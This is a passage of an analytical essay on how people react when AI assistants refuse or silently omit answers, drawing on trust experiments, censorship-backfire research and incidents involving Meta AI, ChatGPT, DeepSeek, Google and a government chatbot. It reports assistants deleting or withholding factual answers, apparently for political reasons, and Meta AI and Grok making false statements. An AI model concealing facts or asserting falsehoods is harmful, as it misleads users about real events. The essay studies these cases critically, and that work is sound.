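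Silver and Shaw also tested whether giving a reason for declining to take a side helps. They asked 548 people to imagine a group of friends who shared their opinion on gun control, and a new acquaintance in the group who either disagreed openly or declined to take a side. Higher numbers in the middle column mean that participants thought the acquaintance disagreed with them more strongly.

| What the acquaintance did | Trust (1 to 7) | Inferred disagreement (−3 to 3) | Seemed informed |
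|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed openly | 5.29 | 1.52 | 4.19 |
| Declined without a reason | 4.46 | 0.81 | 4.33 |
| Declined, and said they try not to discuss politics with friends | 4.80 | 0.78 | 4.10 |
| Declined, and said both sides have good arguments | 4.97 | 0.27 | 4.69 |
| Declined, and said they didn't know enough | 5.04 | 0.23 | 2.79 |

Citing a general policy of not discussing politics, the reason America.gov's chatbot gave, did almost nothing to stop participants from inferring disagreement. Claiming ignorance or seeing merit on both sides worked much better, and seeing merit on both sides also made the acquaintance seem best informed. Either reply is fine on gun control if it is true. But an assistant that gave either one when asked whether soldiers killed protesters in 1989 would earn more trust by misleading its users, and saying that both sides have good arguments would be false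 balance.

Silver and Shaw found that this distrust did not extend to speakers who seemed to hold a sincere middle position or who had no incentive to manage an impression. But observers often doubt claims of neutrality. *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds* (Kelly, 2026) describes another 11 studies, from the University of Virginia, in which people were sceptical of those who said they were neutral on controversial issues. Gabrielle Adams, who co-led the research, told Kelly that people judge them "basically as immoral as someone who holds an opposing viewpoint".

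The studies of neutrality concern opinions, and a person may have no opinion about the national anthem. The dating and hiring experiments are a better comparison for factual questions, because a job applicant knows whether he has used drugs. A user who assumes that an assistant knows who won an election has similar reason to think it is hiding the answer when it refuses to say.

### Do users blame the machine or its maker?

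In all of these studies, the one who stayed silent was a person, and people may judge a chatbot differently. The distrust that John and colleagues found depends on a choice to hide something, and the distrust that Silver and Shaw found depends on a strategic motive. A user who thinks of an assistant as a program with no interests of its own has no reason to distrust it for refusing. She may still wonder who made it refuse, as El Touny did with Copilot. Either the company chose the rule or a government imposed it, and both have interests to protect.

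The experiments with chatbots can't show whether people reason this way. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, overall ratings did not fall when the system refused, which is consistent with the idea that people forgive machines. But nobody had an obvious motive to hide the answers to the questions, and the researchers had removed company logos from the screen, so participants had no particular company to suspect. People who open an app called DeepSeek or a website called America.gov have more information about who might be behind a refusal.

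What users infer from a refusal could depend on why they think the company avoids the topic. Silver and Shaw's participants inferred a speaker's opinion from whom he might offend. Similarly, if a user thinks an American company is afraid of offending its customers, she may infer that its assistant secretly disagrees with her. Conservatives and liberals would then suspect opposite biases after reading the same refusal. If she thinks a Chinese company is afraid of its government, she may infer that the true answer would embarrass that government. That inference changes her beliefs about the historical event as well as the assistant. Both examples are extrapolations from how people judge other people, and a user might think of neither explanation.

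Assistants usually refuse by saying "I can't", which may make users less suspicious because it presents the refusal as an inability. People are less suspicious of someone who doesn't know than of someone who won't say. The acquaintance who claimed ignorance about guns was trusted almost as much as an open opponent, but scored only 2.79 for seeming informed. An assistant that says it can't discuss an election may likewise seem incompetent rather than deceitful, although the inability is harder to believe if the assistant has just explained the electoral college in detail.

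## When do people conclude that a topic is being censored?

The experiments on refusals did not measure whether participants suspected censorship. But users have publicly accused companies of censorship several times after an assistant or an AI search feature avoided a subject. Four incidents from 2024 and 2025 drew enough press coverage to compare what people concluded with what had happened. In three of them, something was blocking the answer, but there is good evidence for the suspected motive only in DeepSeek's case.

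### Meta AI and the shooting in Butler

On 13 July 2024, a gunman shot at Donald Trump during a campaign rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Later that month, users found that Meta AI, the assistant in Meta's apps, would not discuss the shooting. Cercone and Swann (2024), of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describe a screenshot in which someone asked about the assassination attempt. Meta AI replied, "I can't assist with that," and added that it didn't always have the latest information. The same person then got a detailed answer about Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, which she had announced eight days after the shooting. A lack of recent information therefore does not explain the refusal well.

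When another user asked Meta AI to explain the difference, it replied that the assassination attempt was "a fictional event" and that the Harris campaign was real.

Donald Trump Jr. wrote that "Big Tech" was interfering in the election again to help Harris, and Trump told his supporters to "go after Meta and Google". Google drew criticism because its search box had failed to suggest the shooting as people typed. Meta had also put a fact-check label on a genuine photograph of Trump raising his fist after the attack, because its software confused it with a doctored copy. People who already distrusted these companies could now point to three mistakes that all seemed to hurt Trump.

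Kaplan (2024), Meta's vice president of global policy, confirmed part of the suspicion in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*. He wrote that Meta had programmed the assistant not to answer questions about the shooting because early reports contained so much confusion and conspiracy theory that the company preferred a generic reply to a wrong one. He admitted that Meta should have updated the reply sooner. He attributed the "fictional event" answers to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements, and denied that either of Meta's problems came from bias.

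The block was deliberate, by Meta's own account. Nobody has independently confirmed the company's explanation, but it is more convincing than a plot to elect Harris. Google's search box had a similar precaution against political violence, which Google said was out of date. Three PolitiFact staff members repeated the questions on 29 and 30 July. All three got a summary of the shooting, and one also got the false statement that Harris had not announced a run, which a company trying to help her is unlikely to have wanted.

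Letting an assistant speculate about the attack also had risks. DFRLab's *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* (2024) describes an X user who said they had asked Grok about the gunman's supposed appearance in a video from the investment company BlackRock. Grok allegedly replied that the odds of a coincidence were "extremely low", and the user declared the shooting an inside job, "according to artificial intelligence".

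### The name ChatGPT could not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It stopped, displayed the message "I'm unable to produce a response", and ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, and other users found a few more names that caused it.

Some people thought that David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family, had arranged it. Others suspected a request under European privacy law, which lets people ask companies to remove their data. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* mentions a third theory, about a Chechen member of the Islamic State who had used the name David Mayer as an alias. One user quoted in The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* concluded more generally that people with enough means would have ChatGPT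 controlled to protect their interests.

The Rothschild theory was easy to test. According to ZME Science, ChatGPT talked freely about "David de Rothschild" and failed only on the exact words "David Mayer". Anyone trying to hide the heir would have blocked the more obvious name too. De Rothschild told The Guardian that he had not asked for his name to be removed and blamed conspiracy theories for the story.

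OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer. According to a TechCrunch report cited by Mind Matters, the company also described internal privacy tools and said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect them. Users who guessed that privacy was involved were therefore closest, although there is no evidence that anyone named David Mayer made a privacy request.

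The cause is only partly known, because OpenAI did not explain why the tool had picked out this name. The other names don't follow an obvious rule either, and grievances against ChatGPT or OpenAI don't fully explain them. ChatGPT would not write the name of Turley, who had accused it of inventing a sexual harassment scandal about him, but it would still write the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, according to a press report archived by the AI Incident Database.

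Once the name worked again, The Independent asked ChatGPT why it had failed before. Its reply listed privacy concerns, biased data, incomplete datasets and a problem with its filters as possible reasons. These were guesses, since a model doesn't normally have a record of what a separate filter did to its replies.

### DeepSeek's disappearing answers

In January 2025, DeepSeek's assistant became the most downloaded app in Apple's store, and many people outside China tried it on subjects they expected it to avoid. Meyer (2025) reported in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* that when a user asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, the assistant began typing an account of the massacre, then replaced it with an apology saying that the subject was "beyond my current scope". The same thing happened after it had written several paragraphs about human rights violations against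 the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China.

Many users posted similar examples on social media and correctly called them censorship. The assistant had just produced the answer, so it clearly had the information, and Ablove and colleagues' recordings of web traffic later showed Chinese services withdrawing replies in this way. Michael Caster of Article 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, told Meyer that the restrictions matched those on Baidu's Ernie Bot a year earlier. Meyer's article quotes no explanation from DeepSeek, but China's rules on AI are an obvious one. Outsiders still can't tell whether the company or a regulator chose each forbidden subject.

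Meyer also tried a small version of R1 on a laptop, where DeepSeek's servers could not filter its answers. It answered questions about Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs. It gave information about Xi Jinping but refused to discuss whether he had done anything bad, although it answered the same question about Trump. The small version was a different model, made by training an open model from Alibaba or Meta on R1's outputs, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the server's filter.

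When an assistant's answer appears on screen and then disappears, a quick reader learns some of the facts and sees them being removed, whereas a reader sees neither the facts nor their removal when the omission is hidden.

### Trump, Biden and the missing summaries

Google often places an AI Overview, a short generated summary, above its search results. On 30 September 2025, The Verge reported that when users searched for whether Trump showed signs of dementia, Google said no overview was available, while the same question about Joe Biden got an answer. The Daily Beast reported accusations that Google was hiding results. Other journalists then ran their own searches, some in ordinary Google Search and some in AI Mode, a separate tab that normally gives a longer written answer.

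| Who searched | Where | Question about Trump | Question about Biden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Independent | Ordinary search | Notice that no summary was available | Summary |
| The Independent | AI Mode | List of ten news reports | Summary |
| Newsweek | Ordinary search | Links only | Summary |
| Media Nation | Ordinary search | Links only | Links only |
| Media Nation | AI Mode | Links only | Detailed summary |

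The Independent's results come from Lubin's *Google AI Overview appears to block results*. Whether the notice appeared depended on the question's wording. It appeared when Lubin asked whether Trump was in cognitive decline, but no longer appeared for The Verge's question. In Newsweek's test, as relayed by AlterNet, Google provided summaries for both Barack Obama and George W. Bush, reporting no credible public evidence of dementia. The last two rows come from Media Nation's *Google appears to be throttling AI searches* (2025), published two days after the original story.

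A Google spokesperson told Lubin that its systems automatically determine where an AI response will be useful, that they are "not always 100 percent consistent", and that AI Mode may show links for topics such as current events. This could explain some of the difference, since Trump was the sitting president and much more in the news than his predecessors. But it doesn't explain well why The Independent and Media Nation both got a written answer about Biden in AI Mode and only links about Trump.

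Critics could easily suggest a motive. That same week, Google had agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspension from its subsidiary YouTube. Earlier in September, Google's chief executive had praised the administration's AI plans at a White House dinner. Jay Peters of The Verge, quoted in Media Nation, thought Google might fear Trump's reaction but might also worry about getting a sensitive subject wrong. Either or both could be true, and nobody outside Google has established the cause.

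### America.gov in 2026

In the clearest comparable incident in 2026, the America.gov chatbot suddenly became reluctant to say who had won the 2020 election. People could prove the change because they had saved the earlier answers. Senator Adam Schiff had posted a screenshot of the chatbot saying that Biden won, and commented that this was finally "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration". The Straits Times reported that on the first day the chatbot had also denied that fraud changed the result, citing official federal assessments. On the second day, it refused to answer the same question.

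CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale reported the change, and many readers will have learned of his report through headlines such as Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026). That headline presents the reprogramming as fact, but the article says only that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot. The White House neither confirmed nor denied this, but promised that the site would "continue to be updated" with accurate information.

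The suspicion of censorship is easier to believe here than it was with Google, because the president's administration runs the chatbot. The evidence is still circumstantial. The chatbot refused to answer Lotz's questions about the election, Obama's birthplace and the attack on the Capitol, all subjects on which it had contradicted Trump. But it was answering again later that day, and a colleague in Florida got different replies by phrasing the question differently.

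### Right about the block, less often about the motive

When people conclude that a topic is being censored, they infer that somebody has blocked the information and that the blocking was done because a powerful person or group wants it hidden. The evidence for these two claims can differ greatly.

| Incident | Was something blocking the answer? | Suspected motive | Support for that motive |
|---|---|---|---|
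| Meta AI, 2024 | Yes, as Meta confirmed | To help Harris | Very weak |
| ChatGPT, 2024 | Yes, a tool that OpenAI says made a mistake | To protect a powerful man | None |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Yes, and users watched it happen | To obey the Chinese government | Strong |
| Google, 2025 | Unknown | To please Trump | Circumstantial |
| America.gov, 2026 | Probably | To stop contradicting Trump | Circumstantial, but stronger than for Google |

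Meta's case shows how someone could keep believing a half-correct theory after an official explanation. A person who believed that Meta was hiding the shooting to help Harris would learn from Kaplan's statement that Meta had told its assistant not to discuss it. The statement also denied bias, but she already distrusted the company. She could easily treat the admission as proof of the whole theory, though no survey seems to have checked whether people did.

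These incidents are also a biased sample, because they reached the news only after somebody noticed them. Each began with something visible, such as an error message, a refusal or a vanishing paragraph, rather than with a fluent answer that left out a central fact. Three of the five involve Trump, probably more because many people will test and share a story about him than because assistants avoid him more than other subjects.

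Systematic testing finds cases that users may never notice. The Associated Press reported that Claude would not write a pamphlet about Thailand's king. Someone who asked only for that pamphlet would have seen a single refusal and had little reason to try the same request for Trump. We therefore can't tell from the incidents what share of refusals makes people suspicious, and it could be tiny given how many questions people ask.

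### What makes a refusal look like censorship?

Four cues recur in these stories: an answer that visibly disappears, unequal treatment of matching questions, a known political motive, and other users who get the same result. Nobody seems to have tested them separately in an experiment, so their relative influence on users is unknown, but it is still possible to judge how good each one is as evidence of censorship.

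A visible deletion is very good evidence that an answer was blocked, because it rules out ignorance, the main innocent explanation for an ordinary refusal. It is much weaker evidence of why the answer was blocked. ChatGPT also broke off mid-reply when it reached the name "David Mayer", apparently because of a faulty privacy tool. The content DeepSeek deleted, rather than the way it disappeared, pointed to the Chinese government.

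People often compare an assistant's answers to matching questions themselves. In a discussion on the forum Lemmy, *Forget the spokesperson, just ask Google AI directly*, one user argued that a company worried about medical claims could have blocked questions about any public figure and dementia, so blocking only those about Trump looked intentional. This reasoning is sound if the questions match. Meta AI's critics compared an assassination attempt with an election campaign, which differ in more than the candidate because only the assassination attempt is violent breaking news. Questions about Trump and Biden match more closely, and Newsweek improved the comparison by adding Obama and Bush. Another serving leader of similar age would have been better still, because Biden, Obama and Bush had all left office.

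Political motives are the least reliable cue, because people can find one for almost any large company. In July 2024, Elon Musk and others accused Google of suppressing searches about Trump to hurt him. Fourteen months later, critics accused it of suppressing AI answers about Trump to protect him. Google's interests may have changed after Trump returned to office, so both accusations could be true. But when people can find a motive for either hurting or protecting him, that motive is weak evidence that a particular omission was deliberate.

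The 2024 accusation also shows why it is important to check other searches before inferring a motive. Musk posted a screenshot in which typing "president donald" brought up "president donald duck" but not Trump. Google replied that the fault affected politicians of both parties and that "President Ba" had brought up "President Barbie" instead of Barack Obama. A user who searched only for Trump would not have seen that other politicians were affected.

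When other users get the same result, chance is a less likely explanation. "David Mayer" failed for one user after another, as it would under a fixed rule. Google's results varied, and when one person in the Lemmy discussion reported getting no answer about Biden either, someone replied, "I don't believe you." Such reports aren't a random sample, since people who get an ordinary answer have less reason to post. Publicity can also change what later users see. A commenter on Media Nation found that searching for Trump and dementia now returned mostly stories about whether Google was limiting the search.

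A user who has seen only one refusal has few of these cues. She may know of a motive for censorship, but she hasn't seen an answer disappear, tried a comparable question or discussed the refusal with anyone. Many users may therefore conclude that a topic is being censored only later, on social media, where people who have never used the assistant can come to the same conclusion.

### How people in China react to learning about digital control

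Suspecting censorship may also change how people feel about the government behind it. In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka tested a related question through an online survey experiment with 4,507 people in mainland China in June and July 2023. Before the experiment, they held 50 interviews with 64 people in ten cities. The study did not involve AI assistants.

Every participant in the survey read one of nine versions of a story about a day in the life of a fictional person called Xiao Zhang. One version included nothing about state control. The others included surveillance, censorship or both, each of which was either personal, affecting Xiao Zhang in particular, or public, affecting everyone. Participants then imagined themselves in Xiao Zhang's place and rated ten emotional reactions. They also rated how far they understood, accepted, supported and were satisfied with the control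 in the story, and then answered the same questions about the government's real digital practices.

The table shows the effect of each addition on its own, compared with the story that mentioned no control. The figures are on combined indices, so they can be compared within a column but not between columns. They are adjusted for differences in age, education, politics and other characteristics.

| What Xiao Zhang learned | Positive emotions | Negative emotions | Attitude to the story's controls | Attitude to real practices |
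|---|---|---|---|---|
| His or her own posts, comments and likes kept disappearing | −0.41 | +0.17 | −0.40 | −0.07 |
| Websites, posts and accounts once available were gone | −0.48 | +0.30 | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| Authorities recorded his or her payments, travel and chats | −0.48 | +0.47 | −0.72 | −0.41 |
| Cameras tracked everyone in public places | −0.27 | +0.14 | −0.32 | −0.17 |

(The nine groups add up to 4,507 people, but the regression behind these figures lists 4,057, a difference that may be a misprint or may reflect missing answers.)

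People lost positive feelings more consistently than they gained negative ones. Happiness fell in all eight groups that read about control, and the sense of security fell in five of them. In the main comparison, negative emotions rose clearly in only three groups, all of which read about surveillance aimed at Xiao Zhang personally. Censorship lowered positive feelings about as much as personal surveillance did, but its effect on attitudes to the situation in the story was only a little over half as large. Both kinds of censorship also increased an index of surprise, curiosity and indifference.

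Neither censorship story significantly changed what participants said about the government's real practices. Guo and Kostka offer two explanations. Participants may have hidden their opinions as a precaution, because the survey asked people in China about their government. Across all the groups, attitudes were 4.9 per cent more favourable to the real practices than to the fictional ones. Alternatively, people may justify the controls they live under, for instance by telling themselves that they are not the target. The results don't show which explanation is right, but if participants were afraid to answer honestly, the true effects are probably larger than the measured ones.

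The researchers also estimated that the loss of positive feelings accounted for 40 to 80 per cent of the effect on attitudes, and the rise in negative feelings for 3 to 10 per cent. These shares are less certain than the basic comparisons because the researchers assigned the stories at random but not the emotions. Something else, such as a general distrust of the state, could have affected both feelings and attitudes.

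### Who is not disturbed?

The strongest reactions came from people between their late twenties and mid-thirties, people with more education, people who often read foreign news and people who had been abroad. Communist Party membership and familiarity with VPNs, the software that people use to get round website blocks, made less difference.

Several interviewees hardly noticed cameras in public places. One compared them to being seen by other people in the street, and another supported them because they help the police, adding that "only criminals will mind". Interviewees were seldom this indifferent to censorship. It made some angry or confused, while others thought it normal. One who thought it normal argued that every country has things people can't say, and that people should follow the local consensus. Another was furious at first and felt choked, but said the anger gave way to doubt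 and a sense that things were strange.

Knowing about a restriction is different from objecting to it, and the difference matters for any prediction about assistants. Guo and Kostka separate awareness that digital control exists from awareness that it is repressive, and their experiment was about the second. Two people could watch DeepSeek delete the same paragraph and both conclude that Chinese rules required it, but one might think worse of the government while the other might see a company obeying the law.

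The experiment can't help predict who will infer censorship, because participants read a story that described the control and explained that the missing posts and websites had broken the country's regulations. When an assistant refuses to answer, the user usually has to guess why. The survey also had no question about what participants thought the missing material contained, so it can't show whether suspicion makes people more likely to believe that a hidden event took place.

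It is also unclear whether a refusal would feel personal, because the assistant turns down the user's own question in a private conversation but applies the same rule to everyone. Guo and Kostka cite research by Zhu and Fu (2021) in which people tended to protest when censors removed their own posts but stay silent when censors removed strangers' posts. Users might therefore be more likely to protest if they think of a refused question as their own speech than if they think of it as a missing encyclopaedia page.

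People's positive feelings fell more than their anger rose, which may be the most useful finding for assistants. If users of assistants react the same way, some who recognise censorship will feel less comfortable but say nothing. Complaints on social media would then undercount the people who noticed, especially in countries where complaining is risky.

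## Does avoidance send people looking for the topic?

Somebody who suspects an assistant is censoring a topic can also look for the answer elsewhere. If enough people do this, avoiding the topic will draw attention to it. Research on blocked websites and banned speeches suggests that this happens only under fairly narrow conditions. People have to notice the censorship, want the censored material and have a way to get it. Nobody seems to have measured what users do after an assistant avoids a question, so any conclusion about assistants has to be extrapolated from older kinds of censorship.

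### The photograph of Streisand's house

In February 2003, the singer Barbra Streisand sued the photographer Kenneth Adelman for $50 million because his online archive of the California coast included a picture of her Malibu house. *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (Jansen and Martin, 2015) reports that the picture had six downloads before the lawsuit, two of them by her own lawyers. After news of the lawsuit spread, people downloaded it more than 420,000 times within a month.

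The Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to suppress information leads more people to seek it or learn of it. Mike Masnick coined the name in the Techdirt article *Since When Is It Illegal To Just Mention A Trademark Online?* (2005), about a beach resort whose lawyers had ordered a website of urinal photographs to stop using the resort's name. The lawyers also claimed copyright in their letter to stop the website from publishing it. Masnick wondered how long lawyers would take to realise that such demands draw attention to things that almost nobody would otherwise have seen.

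In *Exploring the Streisand Effect*, Bradshaw (2020) distinguishes the effect from censorship that fails to stop information spreading, and from censorship that damages the censor's reputation without spreading the information further. DeepSeek's disappearing answers about Tiananmen Square harmed its reputation, but nobody has shown that they led more people to read about 1989.

According to Bradshaw, censorship attracts attention because people enjoy a conflict, take the attempt to suppress information as a sign that it is valuable, and resent being controlled. An assistant's refusal usually involves little conflict, because there is no underdog to support against a rich plaintiff. It can also be a weak sign of value. Bradshaw notes that people learn less from each act of censorship when the censor suppresses things all the time, so an assistant that refuses every political question gives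 no hint about which one is worth looking up.

### Five ways to prevent outrage

Jansen and Martin warn that collections of Streisand effect cases are a misleading sample because they include only censorship that failed. Schools and workplaces routinely ban things without any backlash. To explain why some censorship backfires and some doesn't, Jansen and Martin list five tactics that powerful people use to keep the public from getting angry. The last column of the table, which is not theirs, suggests the closest thing an assistant might do.

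| Tactic | Example from Jansen and Martin | Closest equivalent in an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the censorship | A British court order barred newspapers from reporting a question in parliament, and from mentioning the order | A hidden omission |
| Devalue the target | American authorities brushed off reporters who were investigating plots against Fidel Castro as cranks | A refusal that makes the question sound improper |
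| Reinterpret what happened, by lying, playing it down, blaming others or framing it kindly | Streisand's lawsuit presented the issue as one of privacy | "I can't help with that", or a false claim that there isn't enough information |
| Use official channels to give an appearance of justice | Under the Nazis, formal complaints about the killing of disabled people led nowhere | None obvious |
| Intimidate or reward people | McDonald's offered to settle with two activists it had sued, on condition of confidentiality | None obvious |

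Censors who hide the censorship itself may not need the other tactics. Jansen and Martin give the example of Echelon, an electronic spying system run by the United States and four allies. Even its name was secret. Activists in Britain uncovered parts of it in the 1970s and 1980s, and a New Zealand investigator, Nicky Hager, published a book about it in 1996. Specialists knew about the system, but most of the public did not until Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. Jansen and Martin compare such cases to an onion, with a few well-informed people at the centre and, in each layer further out, more people who know less.

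The British court order shows how an attempt to hide information can fail. The commodity trader Trafigura obtained it in 2009 to stop newspapers reporting a parliamentary question about the alleged dumping of toxic waste in the Ivory Coast. The Guardian told its readers that it could not report a question in parliament, and Twitter users identified the company and the question overnight. By midday, Trafigura had given up trying to block the reporting. But when an AI assistant leaves something out of an answer, the user usually doesn't know, and the company that makes the assistant has little reason to tell them.

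Failed attempts at censorship are easier to count than successful ones. Jansen and Martin point out that the most successful attempts may remain completely unknown, and Bradshaw thinks it is difficult to estimate what share of attempts backfire.

### The speech that students could not hear

In a 1973 experiment by Stephen Worchel and Susan Arnold, participants expected to hear a speech in favour of a position, then learned that a group had censored it. They became keener to hear the speech, and their opinions moved towards the position it would have taken, whether the censor was a group that people generally liked or one they disliked. *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change* (Worchel, Arnold and Baker, 1975) reports these results and attributes them to reactance, the urge to restore a threatened freedom.

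In another part of the 1973 experiment, the experimenter said he would ignore the censor and play the speech anyway. Participants then had no lost freedom to restore, and their reactions depended on how they felt about the censor. Those who had heard that a popular group wanted to ban the speech were less keen to hear it and agreed with it less than those who had heard nothing about a ban.

Worchel, Arnold and Baker then tested 194 psychology students at the University of North Carolina with two speeches. One argued that police should never be allowed on campus, which most students disagreed with, and the other argued that mixed dormitories were good for university life, which most agreed with. The supposed censor was either the campus YM-YWCA, which students liked, or the John Birch Society, a right-wing group they disliked. Some students also heard that the censor had just finished a two-year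 study of the subject and wanted to hold back the speech until it had analysed the results.

Students rated their desire to hear the tape from 1 (very much) to 21 (very little). Those who still expected to hear the dormitory speech gave an average rating of 10.5. In seven of the eight censorship conditions, the average was between 4.8 and 5.9, so the ban made students much more interested. Interest fell in the eighth condition, in which the YM-YWCA, with its two-year study, banned the unpopular speech about police. The average there was 13.9.

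The students' opinions also changed. On a scale from 1 (agree) to 21 (disagree), students who knew of no ban rated the statement about police 16.4 on average. In three of the four conditions where somebody had banned that speech, the average was closer to agreement, between about 11 and 12.4, though no student had heard any of the argument.

This is unusually direct evidence that a ban can change what people think about a subject, but it concerns opinions about campus rules, not beliefs about whether an event happened. The students also knew what the speech would have argued and who had banned it, whereas a user who reads "I can't help with that" isn't told what the answer would have said or who decided to withhold it. Because the students had no way to get the tape, Worchel and colleagues measured how much they said they wanted to hear it, not whether they tried to find it. The comparison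 group may have reported less desire to hear the tape partly because they thought they were about to hear it.

Worchel and colleagues concluded that censors would gain little by justifying themselves, because students' reactions did not vary with how good they thought the censor's reasons were. Their experiment can't really settle this, because only the "expert" censors had given a reason (the unfinished study), so the effect of an explanation can't be separated from the effect of expertise.

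### China blocks Instagram

On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland, so people there needed a VPN to keep using it. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2018) sampled users whose posts were tagged with a location in mainland China. They found an average of 6,368 a day before the block and 3,376 after it, so about 53 per cent kept access. They estimate that 8 to 16 million people got round the block, based on rough assumptions about how many people post and tag their location. One VPN app, VPN Express, rose from 1,229th to sixth in China's iPhone download rankings overnight.

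The same software gave them access to other blocked sites. On the day of the block, people in mainland China created Twitter accounts at more than six times the usual rate. Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked, all of them political, received about 160,000 more views than in the week before. That figure covers readers worldwide, so some of the increase may have come from outside the mainland. But the pages they opened included ones about the 1989 crackdown, China's leaders and the list of websites blocked in China. Hobbs and Roberts think this looks like the behaviour of people who had just got past the firewall, because long-time VPN users would presumably have read those pages already.

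Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. They think people kept using Instagram out of habit, and the VPN they downloaded to reach it also gave them access to other blocked sites. They say it was not a Streisand effect, because Instagram use would have risen if the block had made people more interested in it, but use fell by almost half.

Several details support their explanation. The people who stayed on Instagram had received more likes and comments before the block than those who left, so they had more to lose. Almost 80 per cent of the first accounts that new Twitter users followed were in entertainment, the arts or sport. One newcomer who wanted a replacement for Instagram was pleased to be able to follow Justin Bieber. Only 1 per cent of the newcomers' first ten tweets mentioned Hong Kong politics, compared with 3 per cent for established users. By their second day on the site,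 though, the newcomers were starting to resemble established users.

The protests alone probably don't explain the jump in Twitter use in mainland China, because they began on 26 September and the jump came only when China blocked Instagram. Twitter use in Hong Kong, where the protests took place, did not jump.

Some of the newcomers were still discussing politics three years later. About six times as many people had joined Twitter in the week after the block as in an average week before it. When Liu Xiaobo died in July 2017, about three times as many of them tweeted about him as people who had joined in an average earlier week. The typical newcomer was therefore less political, and about half as likely to tweet about him, so the total was higher only because so many more people had joined.

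### Free access and little interest

The Instagram users already had something they wanted on the other side of the firewall. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when people get access without that motive. They gave university students in Beijing free tools for bypassing censorship for 18 months, kept others as a comparison group, and recorded which foreign websites the students with the tools visited. (The 2018 version counts 1,800 students. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford research centre's summary of the version published in 2019, counts about 1,400.)

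Nearly half the students never used the tool, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked news sites. SCCEI reports that fewer than 5 per cent of the students who got no encouragement used it to read foreign news.

For four months, Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news, first with newsletters about foreign websites and then with news quizzes that paid small prizes. These students went from reading almost nothing in the Chinese edition of the New York Times to reading it for 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading it after the prizes stopped. In 2016, the Chinese media barely covered the fiftieth anniversary of the Cultural Revolution. *Breaching the Great Firewall* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that the encouraged students spent an average of nine minutes on the New York Times around the anniversary, while students with only the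 free tool spent about two.

Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated how useful the foreign sites were. If the students had been afraid of punishment or bored by politics, a few quizzes should not have changed their habits for so long. About 23 per cent of those who started reading the sites because of the experiment later paid to keep their access. Yang told the American Economic Association that growing up with a blocked internet may itself reduce people's demand for foreign information, and that "we need to tell people where to look."

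Reading uncensored news changed what students knew and believed. SCCEI reports that students newly exposed to it were 42.4 per cent more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong. They also became more pessimistic about China's economy and trusted its government less. The effects were largest among students with few other sources of uncensored information, so the people who would gain most from looking for it may have had little chance to find out that it is worthwhile.

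The knowledge also didn't spread very far. When an active reader of foreign news learned about a sensitive event, her roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculate that this effect was too small to inform most students, given how few had uncensored access before the experiment. If one user discovers that an assistant has left something out, her friends may hear about it, but it probably won't spread much further.

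### Pages that people found by accident

People also learn things they never set out to look for. The Watson Institute's *Censorship's Effect on Incidental Exposure to Information* (2021) describes a study Roberts presented, which examined this using China's complete block of Chinese-language Wikipedia, which began on 19 May 2015. Roberts and a co-author distinguished readers who looked for a page from those who came across it. Readers in mainland China were much more likely to come across pages on politics and history than to look for them.

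After the block, someone who wanted to read about the 1989 protests would have noticed that the page no longer opened. A reader who might have reached it through a link from a page about Beijing lost the same information, but had no particular reason to miss it or to install a VPN.

An assistant can cause this kind of loss too. A user who asks for a short history of Beijing might get an answer that leaves out the 1989 protests. Because she did not ask about them, she will not see a refusal that could draw her attention to them.

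### Awareness, incentive and means

Roberts argues that people's ability to resist censorship depends on whether they know about it, have a reason to look for the information and have the resources to get around the block. These conditions explain why the studies seem to disagree.

| Situation | Awareness | Incentive | Means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students and the banned speech | The experimenter announced the ban | The ban itself | None | They said they wanted to hear it |
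| Instagram users in 2014 | The app stopped working | Daily habit | A VPN | About half kept access, and some went on to read about politics |
| Beijing students with a free tool | Moderate | Weak | Free tool | Almost no foreign news |
| Beijing students with a free tool and encouragement | Moderate | Prizes, then interest | Free tool | A lasting rise in reading |
| Wikipedia readers who found pages by accident | Probably low | Almost none | A VPN | They lost the chance encounters |

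The students with only a free tool are the clearest evidence that access is not enough. UCI Law's *Fear or Friction?* summarises other work by Roberts on the role of awareness. When people know that somebody is censoring information, they often look for more of it and think less of the government. Small obstacles that the public doesn't notice work much better for the censor. In Humboldt Kosmos (2023), Roberts gives the example of a person who has heard about a local protest in China but finds nothing about it online because the posts have quietly disappeared.

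A modest obstacle can keep most people off a blocked site. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that before the Instagram block, internet users in Hong Kong were about 65 times as likely as those on the mainland to tweet on a given day. Mainland users could have bought a VPN, and the government did not punish people for using one, but few found it worth the trouble until they lost something they used every day. APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* reports that Roberts also sees crises as a weakness in this kind of censorship, because people are then willing to make the effort to get around it.

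### What would make an assistant's user look elsewhere?

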